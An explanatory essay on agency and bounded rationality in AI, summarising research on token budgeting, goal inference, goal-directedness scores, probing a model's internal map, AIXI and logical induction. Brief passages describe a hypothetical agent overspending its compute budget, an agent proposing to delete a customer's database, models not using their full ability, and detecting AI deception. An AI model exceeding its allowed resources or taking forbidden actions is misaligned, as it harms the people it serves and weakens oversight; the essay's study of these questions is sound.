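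Training can make a model much better at rationing its tokens. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to predict how many tokens a problem would need and to skip problems it was unlikely to solve. The model was then rewarded for correct answers whose length matched its prediction. On three-problem tests with the harder problems first and a budget of 512 tokens, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, scored 0.49.

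Part of this gain came from solving more problems within the budget, whatever their order. With the easy problems first, the small model's score also rose, from 0.55 to 1.08. But putting the hard problems first instead lowered the untrained model's score by 73% and the trained model's by only 14%. Predicting length helped most when tokens were scarce, but with 1,024 tokens, a version trained only to give correct answers did slightly better.

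Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a table of trials and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model could test one pair of variables after another, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit. With few variables the models mostly tested pairs, and as the number rose towards 16 they tended to switch to elimination. Nobody had rewarded the models for saving effort, so Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from extended reasoning by itself.

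The conflict is smaller than it appears. Hu and colleagues gave each model one problem at a time, so it could adjust its method without having to give up one problem for another. In the tests with shared budgets, models had to make that trade-off. A model could well be good at choosing a method but bad at deciding when to move on to another problem.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), a separate study from R³-Bench, found similar evidence by comparing models with people. Models reasoned longer on the visual puzzles that took people longer. But on any given puzzle, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models did the opposite. A set of intuitive reasoning problems gave a similar result. In a third task, on relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed them separately, and only a joint analysis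 showed a difference. Each model made just 5 to 8 errors on that task, so it provides weak evidence. Each model also tried each item only once, so the comparison is partly between stronger and weaker models rather than between successful and failed attempts by the same model.

### Is every behaviour optimal under some bound?

A sceptic could say that we can use these standards to excuse anything. If a machine can run only one program, that program is the best it can run, however foolish its behaviour. We can also excuse someone who stops thinking too early by assuming that thinking took them a lot of effort, or someone who goes on too long by assuming that it took little. The economist Milton Friedman's "as if" method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allows models of this kind, because it requires only that people behave as if they were maximising under constraints.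 A similar problem arose for goals, since any behaviour maximises some utility function.

An agent's bounds should be fixed without looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Russell and Subramanian specify the environment, the utility function and the machine first, and only then ask which program is best, a standard that most programs fail. R³-Bench also sets the budget in advance, and it separately measures what each model can do with a given amount. If a model spends half its tokens on the first of six problems, we therefore can't explain this away by supposing that its budget was really smaller.

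The objection applies more strongly to Hu and colleagues' argument. Some models kept testing pairs when the outcome followed an "exclusive or" rule, which is true when exactly one of two variables is true. Hu and colleagues suggest that elimination would have taken more effort than it saved. But if the variables take random values, each trial under this rule still eliminates about half of the wrong pairs, compared with three-eighths or fewer under an "and" rule. The likely difficulty is keeping track of the pairs, because no single trial rules out a variable completely. Elimination may take too much effort for that reason, but Hu and colleagues infer the effort from the models' choices instead of measuring it. Similarly, long failed attempts are wasteful only if tokens have a price. If they don't, carrying on may be sensible.

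It can still be unclear what belongs to the machine and what to the program. If a language model's trained weights are part of the machine, its bad habits are bounds and we can judge only what it does within them. If they are part of the program, we can ask whether other weights would have done better on the same hardware. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model and showed that, in its case, other weights did better. The choice depends on whose decision we want to judge, because a developer can change the weights, while a user can usually change only the instructions and the budget.

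### Correctness relative to resources

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes judging an AI agent's decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. Those resources include money and human attention, because an agent also has to decide when a question is worth a supervisor's time. Computer scientists usually call a program correct if it gives the right output for every input, regardless of how long it takes, but Foster argues that this is the wrong test for agents that work out their own course of action as they go. Such an agent may decide well and still fail, or succeed by using far more resources than the task justifies. Foster imagines one that monitors a company's cloud servers, notices something odd, and orders so much extra computing power that it exceeds its budget before anyone sees the bill.

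Foster suggests several criteria for judging behaviour over time. A satisficing criterion sets a level of success that the agent should reach given its resources. A regret bound limits V* − V^π, the difference between the value of an optimal policy and the value of the agent's own policy. A safety envelope is a set of states that the agent must never leave.

The regret bound doesn't quite fit the proposal, because Foster defines the optimal policy as one with full information. An agent can have high regret just because it didn't know something it had no way of finding out. Comparing the agent with the best program that the same machine could have run on the same information would be closer to the stated aim. The satisficing criterion fits better than the regret bound, provided that the evaluator sets the passing level before seeing the result. Otherwise, the evaluator could lower the level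 until any agent passed.

The safety envelope is rightly the same however limited an agent's resources are. Being short of time may excuse a mediocre plan, but not deleting a customer's database. Foster doubts anyone can prove that a system that invents its own plans will never propose such an action, and recommends putting a small, trusted program between the agent and the world to block forbidden actions. Developers would then only have to verify that program, which is far simpler than the agent.

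## How the three concepts depend on one another and come apart

A developer can block an agent's forbidden actions without knowing why the agent proposed them, but must know why to correct the agent. The cause is harder to diagnose because a conclusion about the agent's goals, limits or choices doesn't settle either of the other two.

### Does an agent have to be rational?

Dennett's intentional stance suggests that agency depends on rationality. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett says that an observer who takes this stance "starts with the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward" where necessary. For Dennett, any system that this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. So anyone who attributes goals to a system in this way has already assumed that it is roughly rational.

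Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that we attribute goals and beliefs to bad reasoners all the time. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. If the customer insisted that the boy was rational, she would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is cheating. The natural explanation is that he isn't very good at sums yet. An astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin may also have made an arithmetical mistake, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid that was visible through the window. These explanations describe someone who had a goal and reasoned badly, so they would make no sense if having a goal implied reasoning well.

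Stich's examples refute the strong claim that agents must be ideally rational, but not the weaker claim that they must be minimally rational. Stich accepts that when someone's mistakes become numerous and bizarre enough, we grow reluctant to credit them with beliefs and desires. Agency, understood as a capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, has a similar minimum. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time is steering towards it, though imperfectly, but it wouldn't be if its choices could never improve its chances. Russell and Subramanian's agent function has no such minimum, because it maps percepts to actions without reference to a goal.

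### Does a rational system have to be an agent?

A hypothetical program reads a barometer every morning and outputs a probability of rain. Its probabilities for rain and dry weather add to 1, and rain follows on about 70% of the days when it puts the chance at 70%. Its beliefs, if we can call them that, are coherent and accurate, but it has no aims. If the town began to cancel its market whenever the forecast was bad, the forecasts would have a new effect, but the program would keep producing them as before. It therefore fails the causal test, under which an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

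A forecaster can become an agent. Suppose a program forecasts whether a bank will fail, and customers withdraw their money when it predicts failure. If the program predicts failure because such forecasts tend to make themselves true, it is steering events towards the goal of being accurate. Its probabilities could be just as coherent if it weren't doing this, so we can't tell from their coherence whether it is an agent.

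Practical rationality requires actions and a standard to judge them by. On Russell and Norvig's definition, the standard can be the designer's, so their simple vacuum cleaner can be rational by a measure it doesn't represent. Calling a system's actions rational therefore implies that the system has goals only if we are judging the actions by the system's own goals.

### Is a bounded agent irrational?

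Stich describes two workers who failed to prevent an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically implied a certain equation, and any competent engineer would have recognised that equation as a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived it at the time, because the necessary theorem was proved only six months after the explosion. Otto had memorised a list of emergency instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. He saw it flash, remembered the list, and says it never occurred to him to give the order.

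Both men were bounded, and both fell short of perfect rationality, which makes no allowance for the effort of drawing conclusions. Once we take their limits into account, only Otto's failure looks irrational, because he needed just one obvious step to reach the conclusion. So a bounded agent need not be irrational by a standard that accounts for its limits.

The table applies the three concepts to five cases. The chess program has two seconds left on its clock and plays the best move it has found so far, which loses.

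| System | Is it an agent? | What limits it? | Is it rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On broad definitions, since it steers the temperature towards its owner's setting, but it fails the causal test | One sensor, one switch and no memory | Its actions suit its owner's goal, but it has no goal of its own to judge them by |
| Ideal unbounded maximiser | Yes | Possibly a lack of information, but never of computation | Perfectly |
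| Chess program out of time | Yes | Time | Not perfectly, though it may have made the best use of its two seconds |
| Forecaster with no aims | No | Its data and its computing power | In its beliefs, and it makes no choices for us to judge |
| Able model that stops trying | Yes, though perhaps not in pursuit of the task it was set | No limit that explains the poor result | Unclear until we know what it wants and what effort costs it |

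### Why behaviour can't separate goals from rationality

The last entry is unclear for a reason that more observation won't remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a decision-maker as a pair. The first part is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number. The second is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the decision-maker's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which

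p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that any reward function R is compatible with a given policy π, because a planner can output π whatever R is.

Suppose a model always stops after measuring each block once. Let R be 1 for stopping and 0 for measuring again. At least three descriptions fit:

- The model maximises R. It wants to stop, and it does what it wants.
- The model minimises −R. It wants to go on measuring, and always does the opposite of what it wants.
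- The model is indifferent. Its reward is 0 whatever happens, and it stops out of habit.

All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no new experiment can separate them. This problem is harder than the earlier one of telling whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. If we know that an agent chooses well, we can narrow down its goals by watching it in new settings, but here we don't know that. The difference matters in practice, because someone who wants to help the model get what it wants should let it stop if the first description is correct, but make it continue if the second is.

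Preferring simpler descriptions does not exclude the odder ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the second description is almost as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The same change can be made to any pair, so simplicity can't separate a sensible account of someone's goals from one with exactly opposite goals. The indifferent pair also has a very short program, because it contains little beyond the policy itself.

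They also argue that a sensible account of a human would be longer than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part is a conjecture, and it depends partly on which programming language we use to measure length. Even if it is false, we still can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

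### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what someone wants and whether that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals and rationality that don't come from observed behaviour. An AI system that infers goals needs some of these assumptions too.

A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βR), where R is the action's reward and β is above zero. This rules out the hypothesis that the agent always does the opposite of what it wants. It also lets an observer infer how strong a preference is from how often each option is chosen. If someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, the rewards must differ by ln(0.8/0.2)/β, which is 1.39 when β is 1 and 0.69 when β is 2. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via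 Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an observer who assumes the wrong β gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. But the method works only if people sometimes make the worse choice. If someone always chose tea, an observer could infer that they preferred it, but not by how much.

The weakness of noisy rationality is that people's mistakes aren't just random. In Stich's example, Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and eats it. If he did this every time, an observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that Smith thinks the chocolate is worth the hives. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) determine how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the most common assumptions of this kind. They also derive exact conditions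 for how far real behaviour can depart from an assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

Another approach, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn how people err from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. But someone still has to know those rewards, so this moves the assumption into the data instead of removing it.

Looking inside the decision-maker can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have worked out from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read her algorithm, we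 could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half.

We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but this would reveal her goal only if we assumed she chooses sensibly in that case. If we read her algorithm instead, we would have to assume that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. This is hard to check in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

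### Unknown beliefs make it harder

A system isn't fully predictable even if its goal is known and it always chooses perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best. Two in five of its current patients have good blood pressure. The AI has correctly learned that treatment A works for 40% of all its current patients and treatment B for 60%, so it picks B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

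| | Current patients | New patients, if the AI has world model 1 | New patients, if the AI has world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A works for | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B works for | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| The AI picks | B | B | A |

Both world models fit everything an observer has seen. Three in five of the current patients have poor blood pressure, and the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure improved. Bellot and colleagues prove results about when an observer can rule out a choice in a new environment. This is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. They suggest this could support a limited safety guarantee if the choices the observer can rule out include the dangerous ones.

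We can usually assume that a dog wants food and infer its beliefs from its actions. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of the AI systems they study. This makes it hard to show that a false statement is a lie, since the model may be mistaken. The most convincing evidence would be catching the model acting against a belief it had asserted.

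### Measuring effort relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by making two assumptions. They take the goal from the prompt, and they assume that a model shows its full ability when it does each part of a task separately. They then define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_π₀]).

E[R_π] is the model's average score on the whole task, E[R_π₀] is the average score for acting at random, and E[R_c] is the capability ceiling, the best average score the model's abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluators underestimated the model's abilities. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has no capability ceiling of this kind.

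They set four tasks with simulated blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy tool and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Read the blocks' heights and state how to divide them into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of divisions, evaluating them, and picking the best |
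| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and 20% of updates contain irrelevant Wikipedia text | The three above, plus building the towers requested |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five |

For the first task, they found the ceiling by simulation. They took the true height of each block and added an error drawn from the model's results on a task where it only estimated heights. They then picked the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded the true height of the tower those blocks would make. They repeated this 10,000 times and used similar simulations for the other tasks.

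In March and April 2025 they tested eight models that newer ones have since overtaken: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four or five blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they may have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the same two models scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their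 abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower for goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower and checked whether the model would start again, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers, but still far shorter than it was capable of building. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

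Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length was not the main cause, except perhaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The method depends on the models knowing how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues judged from the transcripts that the models nearly always knew this, though in three of the four tasks the prompt had to hint that a model's first idea might not be the best. They also left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, which may make the models that got stuck look better than they are. They could not test reasoning models properly, because these often made up the environment's replies. All four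 tasks involve stacking blocks, so the stable ordering may not hold for other tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average and the model averages 17 cm. Full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and perfect play 19 cm. Its score is

GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 2/3.

Perfect play would produce a 19 cm tower, but the model can build only 18 cm and averages 17 cm. Of the 2 cm shortfall, 1 cm is due to lack of ability and 1 cm to ability the model doesn't use. A weaker model that can build at most 16 cm and averages 16 cm would score 1 because it uses all its ability, even though its towers are shorter.

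The split is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling. If the first model had also been careless on the subtasks, the evaluators might have estimated its ceiling at 17 cm. The model would then have scored 1, and they would have attributed the whole 2 cm to inability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, which is plausible but hard to verify.

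### Three readings of unused ability

The unused centimetre could still come from weak pursuit of the goal or from a poor rule for when to stop measuring. Or the model may be sensibly saving effort, because another reading would add too little to justify the extra work. This third explanation is less likely because the prompts explicitly allowed unlimited measurements. But it remains possible, since each reading still took another step and more text, and training may have taught the models to limit both.

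Taking few readings can also be a sign of skill. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It built the tallest tower possible with ten readings, instead of the sixteen needed to measure every block four times. An evaluator should therefore look at how much another reading would have helped, which is the value of computation applied to measuring.

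An evaluator could separate the three explanations by announcing a penalty for measuring and then varying it. Suppose the towers average 17 cm after one round of readings (one reading of every block), 17.5 cm after two, 17.8 cm after three and 18 cm after four, with no gain from further rounds. The score is the tower's height minus the penalty for each extra round. The table shows how many rounds three models would take. The first maximises the announced score, the second maximises the same score but with height given half the weight, and the third always measures once.

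| Price of an extra round | Saves effort sensibly | Pursues the goal weakly | Has a poor stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 cm | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.22 cm | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.40 cm | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models behave alike at the highest price, so a single test could easily mislead. Across the whole range of prices, the sensible model takes the best number of rounds. The weakly motivated one stops too early but still responds to the price, while the one with a poor rule doesn't respond to it.

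A model that underestimated the benefit of each round by half would also produce the results in the middle column. The evaluator can check for this by telling the model how much each round adds. If the model then takes the best number of rounds, its estimates were the problem. If it still stops early, weak pursuit becomes the more likely explanation, although Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this conclusion always depends on some assumption about how the model chooses.

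### A useless key and a map inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The map showed the whole grid, so the model never lacked information. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

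They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move on these grids, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

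Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. The detours fit that explanation, and they could reflect a weak second goal or a habit. The result with two routes is weaker evidence, because the route with the key is as good as the other and even a perfectly rational agent could take it every time. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took that route when there was no key, so the model may have preferred it anyway. The model reached the goal almost as often with the key (71.4% of runs) as without it (75.5%).

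To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers called probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were about 70% accurate. They roughly located the model and the goal but were worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map.

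Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is the right kind of evidence for separating the two, but the figure of 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so a wrong move will quite often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one. The researchers attribute this to the probes, which blur the positions of the model and the goal. Allowing for several possible positions improved the match with the decoded grid, but it was bound to, because more moves then count as correct.

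Reasoning also changed the probe results. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from representing the layout of the grid to representing the next step.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the starting point had moved. This changed the model's behaviour only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. So they haven't yet shown that the decoded map guides the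 model. This is a version of the problem with Alice's algorithm.

### When every loss counts as irrationality

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, don't try to separate these causes. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is deployed, whether or not the agent could have known that. The rational value loss of any other action is

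L(a, s) = Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a).

Here s is the current situation, a is the action taken and a° is the perfectly rational one. Q* is the average total reward the agent would get if it took the action and then chose perfectly afterwards. Qian and colleagues describe any agent that doesn't always take the best action as having "bounded rationality".

Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 points by crossing a bridge or 6 by taking the road. Four robots take the road, so each has a loss of 4. The first could not have found out that the bridge had reopened, so it did nothing wrong under the usual definition of perfect rationality, which judges an action by the agent's information. The second had to leave before it could finish comparing the routes. The third had information that the bridge was quicker, but its developers had trained it to prefer quiet roads, so it had a different goal. The fourth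 had the same information as the third and its goal was to earn points, but it chose carelessly, so it was the only one that chose badly by its own standards.

Qian and colleagues explicitly set aside what an agent believes. They argue that modern systems are too opaque for us to assess their capabilities, and that what a system does matters more to the people who deal with it. These are reasonable grounds for measuring losses, but not for calling every loss a failure of rationality. Their introduction also describes a rational action as the best one given all the information available at the time, but their definition uses a different standard.

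Much of the paper is about how an agent's losses change between training and deployment. The paper calls this change the rational risk gap and proves an upper limit for it. One part of the limit grows with the difference between the two environments, and another with the range of value functions the learning method can represent. If the reward for a step can also change by up to φ, the limit for a task of H steps rises by H(H + 1)φ. A system could therefore do what its developers trained it to do and still look less rational because someone later changed the goal. A small gap shows only that an agent's losses are predictable, since an agent that is equally bad in training and deployment has no gap.

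They tested the theory on two simple simulations, using a standard learning method that sometimes picks a worse action at random. The environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones in training but not in deployment. The gap widened as the training environment became more random. In one simulation, Cliff Walking, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Keeping away from the edge is wise in training, where a random step could send the agent over. If the agent still keeps away in deployment, where the environment no longer changes its steps, it loses a little reward on each trip, and its caution counts as irrationality under the measure.

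A total loss is more informative when we can divide it up. Suppose an ideal reasoner with the same noisy readings would build towers of 18.6 cm on average in the earlier example. The model's shortfall of 2 cm is then

19 − 17 = (19 − 18.6) + (18.6 − 18) + (18 − 17).

Of the 2 cm total, the missing information accounts for 0.4 cm, the model's limited ability for 0.6 cm and its unused ability for 1 cm. Rational value losses, added up over the whole task, give only the total. That is enough for a buyer comparing two robots, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether a better measuring tool would help more than a better model.

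## Standards for agents that cannot work out everything their beliefs imply

The ideal reasoner who would build towers of 18.6 cm has the same noisy readings as the model, but works out everything that follows from them. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for knowing every logical and mathematical consequence of one's beliefs. A computer can come close to this with five blocks, but no machine can in many other problems, where the usual theory of rational choice is of little help.

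In an example from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and receive its value, 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, in which agents update their probabilities on evidence and maximise expected utility, the agent should calculate the digit, bet if it is 1, and otherwise take the 0.6. But the agent almost certainly can't do the calculation. If it can't predict the digit any better than a coin toss, the bet seems to be worth 0.5, so the sensible choice is the 0.6.

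The laws of probability forbid the obvious remedy, which is to give each possible value of the digit a probability of ½. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 1. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 0, the agent must be just as sure that it is 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make this argument about the 87,653rd decimal digit in *Logical Induction* and trace the problem back to I. J. Good in 1950.

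We can know a computer's program and still be unsure what it will output, for two reasons. We may not have seen the input, such as the result of a coin toss, or we may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. In the first case we have to look at the coin, and Bayes' rule describes how to update our beliefs on what we see. In the second we can find the output by reasoning alone, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

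Testing whether an agent would accept bets that guarantee a loss doesn't give a usable standard for these agents either. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. By that test, everyone who is not logically omniscient is irrational.

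A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities that give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define them, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. These probabilities therefore aren't definable in arithmetic, so they aren't computable either. When Mercier and colleagues tie them to what is provable instead of what is true, they become definable but still not computable.

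### AIXI, an ideal with unlimited computation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It extends a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and output observations and rewards. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards every program that disagrees with what it has observed so far, then finds the policy π that maximises

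Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q), over all remaining programs q.

R(π, q) is the total reward that policy π would collect from now until a fixed final step if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns 1 point in the shorter program's environment, and going right earns 5 points in the longer program's environment. Each move earns nothing in the other environment. The expected reward is 0.8 points for going left and 1 point for going right, so AIXI goes right, even though the shorter program is four times as probable.

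*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains a guarantee for the predictive half of this scheme. The predictor gives any sequence of observations at least the probability that any one of its hypotheses gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. If we score forecasts in bits, by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the predictor never falls more than 100 bits behind a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence.

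No machine can carry out AIXI's calculation. To find which programs fit its observations, AIXI would have to run them all, and some would run forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify those programs. A machine could keep improving its estimate of the predictor's probabilities, but it could never determine how close the estimate was. Even with a device that could identify the programs that run forever without producing the next output, the predictor would need a stronger one, because it would then have to consider environments that contain such a device.

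AIXI also can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all programs and it isn't one. So the guarantee doesn't cover an environment that contains another AIXI. Kusum studies a predictor that avoids this problem by consulting a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle can answer at random. The resulting predictor is one of its own hypotheses. It also learns partial patterns that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn, such as every even bit repeating the one before it when no computable process generates the odd bits. The change makes the ideal more consistent, but a bounded agent still can't reach it, because a machine can only approximate the oracle.

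### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard of belief that a computer could meet. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence in some formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent prices the shares each day, and a price of $0.50 means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly outputs sentences it has proved.

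A trader is a program that takes the day's prices as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses don't, where "possible" means compatible with the logical relations among the sentences proved so far. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. This weakens the sure-loss test, because a bookmaker who happens to know a theorem can win some money but can't keep winning forever.

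Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm and prove that it meets this criterion. Each day the algorithm adds more traders to a list, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders could gain at most a tiny amount. Every efficient trader eventually joins the list, so none can profit without limit.

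Many good properties follow from the criterion, usually because a market without them would give some trader an endless source of profit:

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a sentence kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could make $0.20 on every swing.
- **Prices become consistent.** If the prices of a sentence and its negation settled at a total other than $1, a trader could profit from the gap every day, like the bookmaker with the two rain tickets.
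- **Prices run ahead of proof.** Suppose a fast program lists one theorem a day, long before the theorem prover reaches it. A trader could profit by buying each theorem while it was cheap, so the prices of newly listed theorems must approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the unproved ones.
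- **Unpredictable facts get sensible odds.** For decimal digits of π that no efficient trader can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

The essay *market logic i* points out that the consistency comes partly from the rules of the market. Traders can bet on any combination of sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not", and classical logic determines what those bets pay. Classical probability emerges because the designers assumed classical logic. The result still matters because the difficult part was getting sensible prices before any proof exists.

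The market can also price sentences about itself. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price today is below $0.50. A price below $0.50 makes the sentence true and worth buying, and any other price makes it false and worth selling. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Over a series of such sentences, the prices approach $0.50.

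A logical inductor's price for every theorem eventually approaches $1, but no program can calculate in advance how long that will take. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and checking whether the price was still too low after the calculated time. Turing's result implies that no program can decide this. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which has inspired practical methods even though nobody can compute it.

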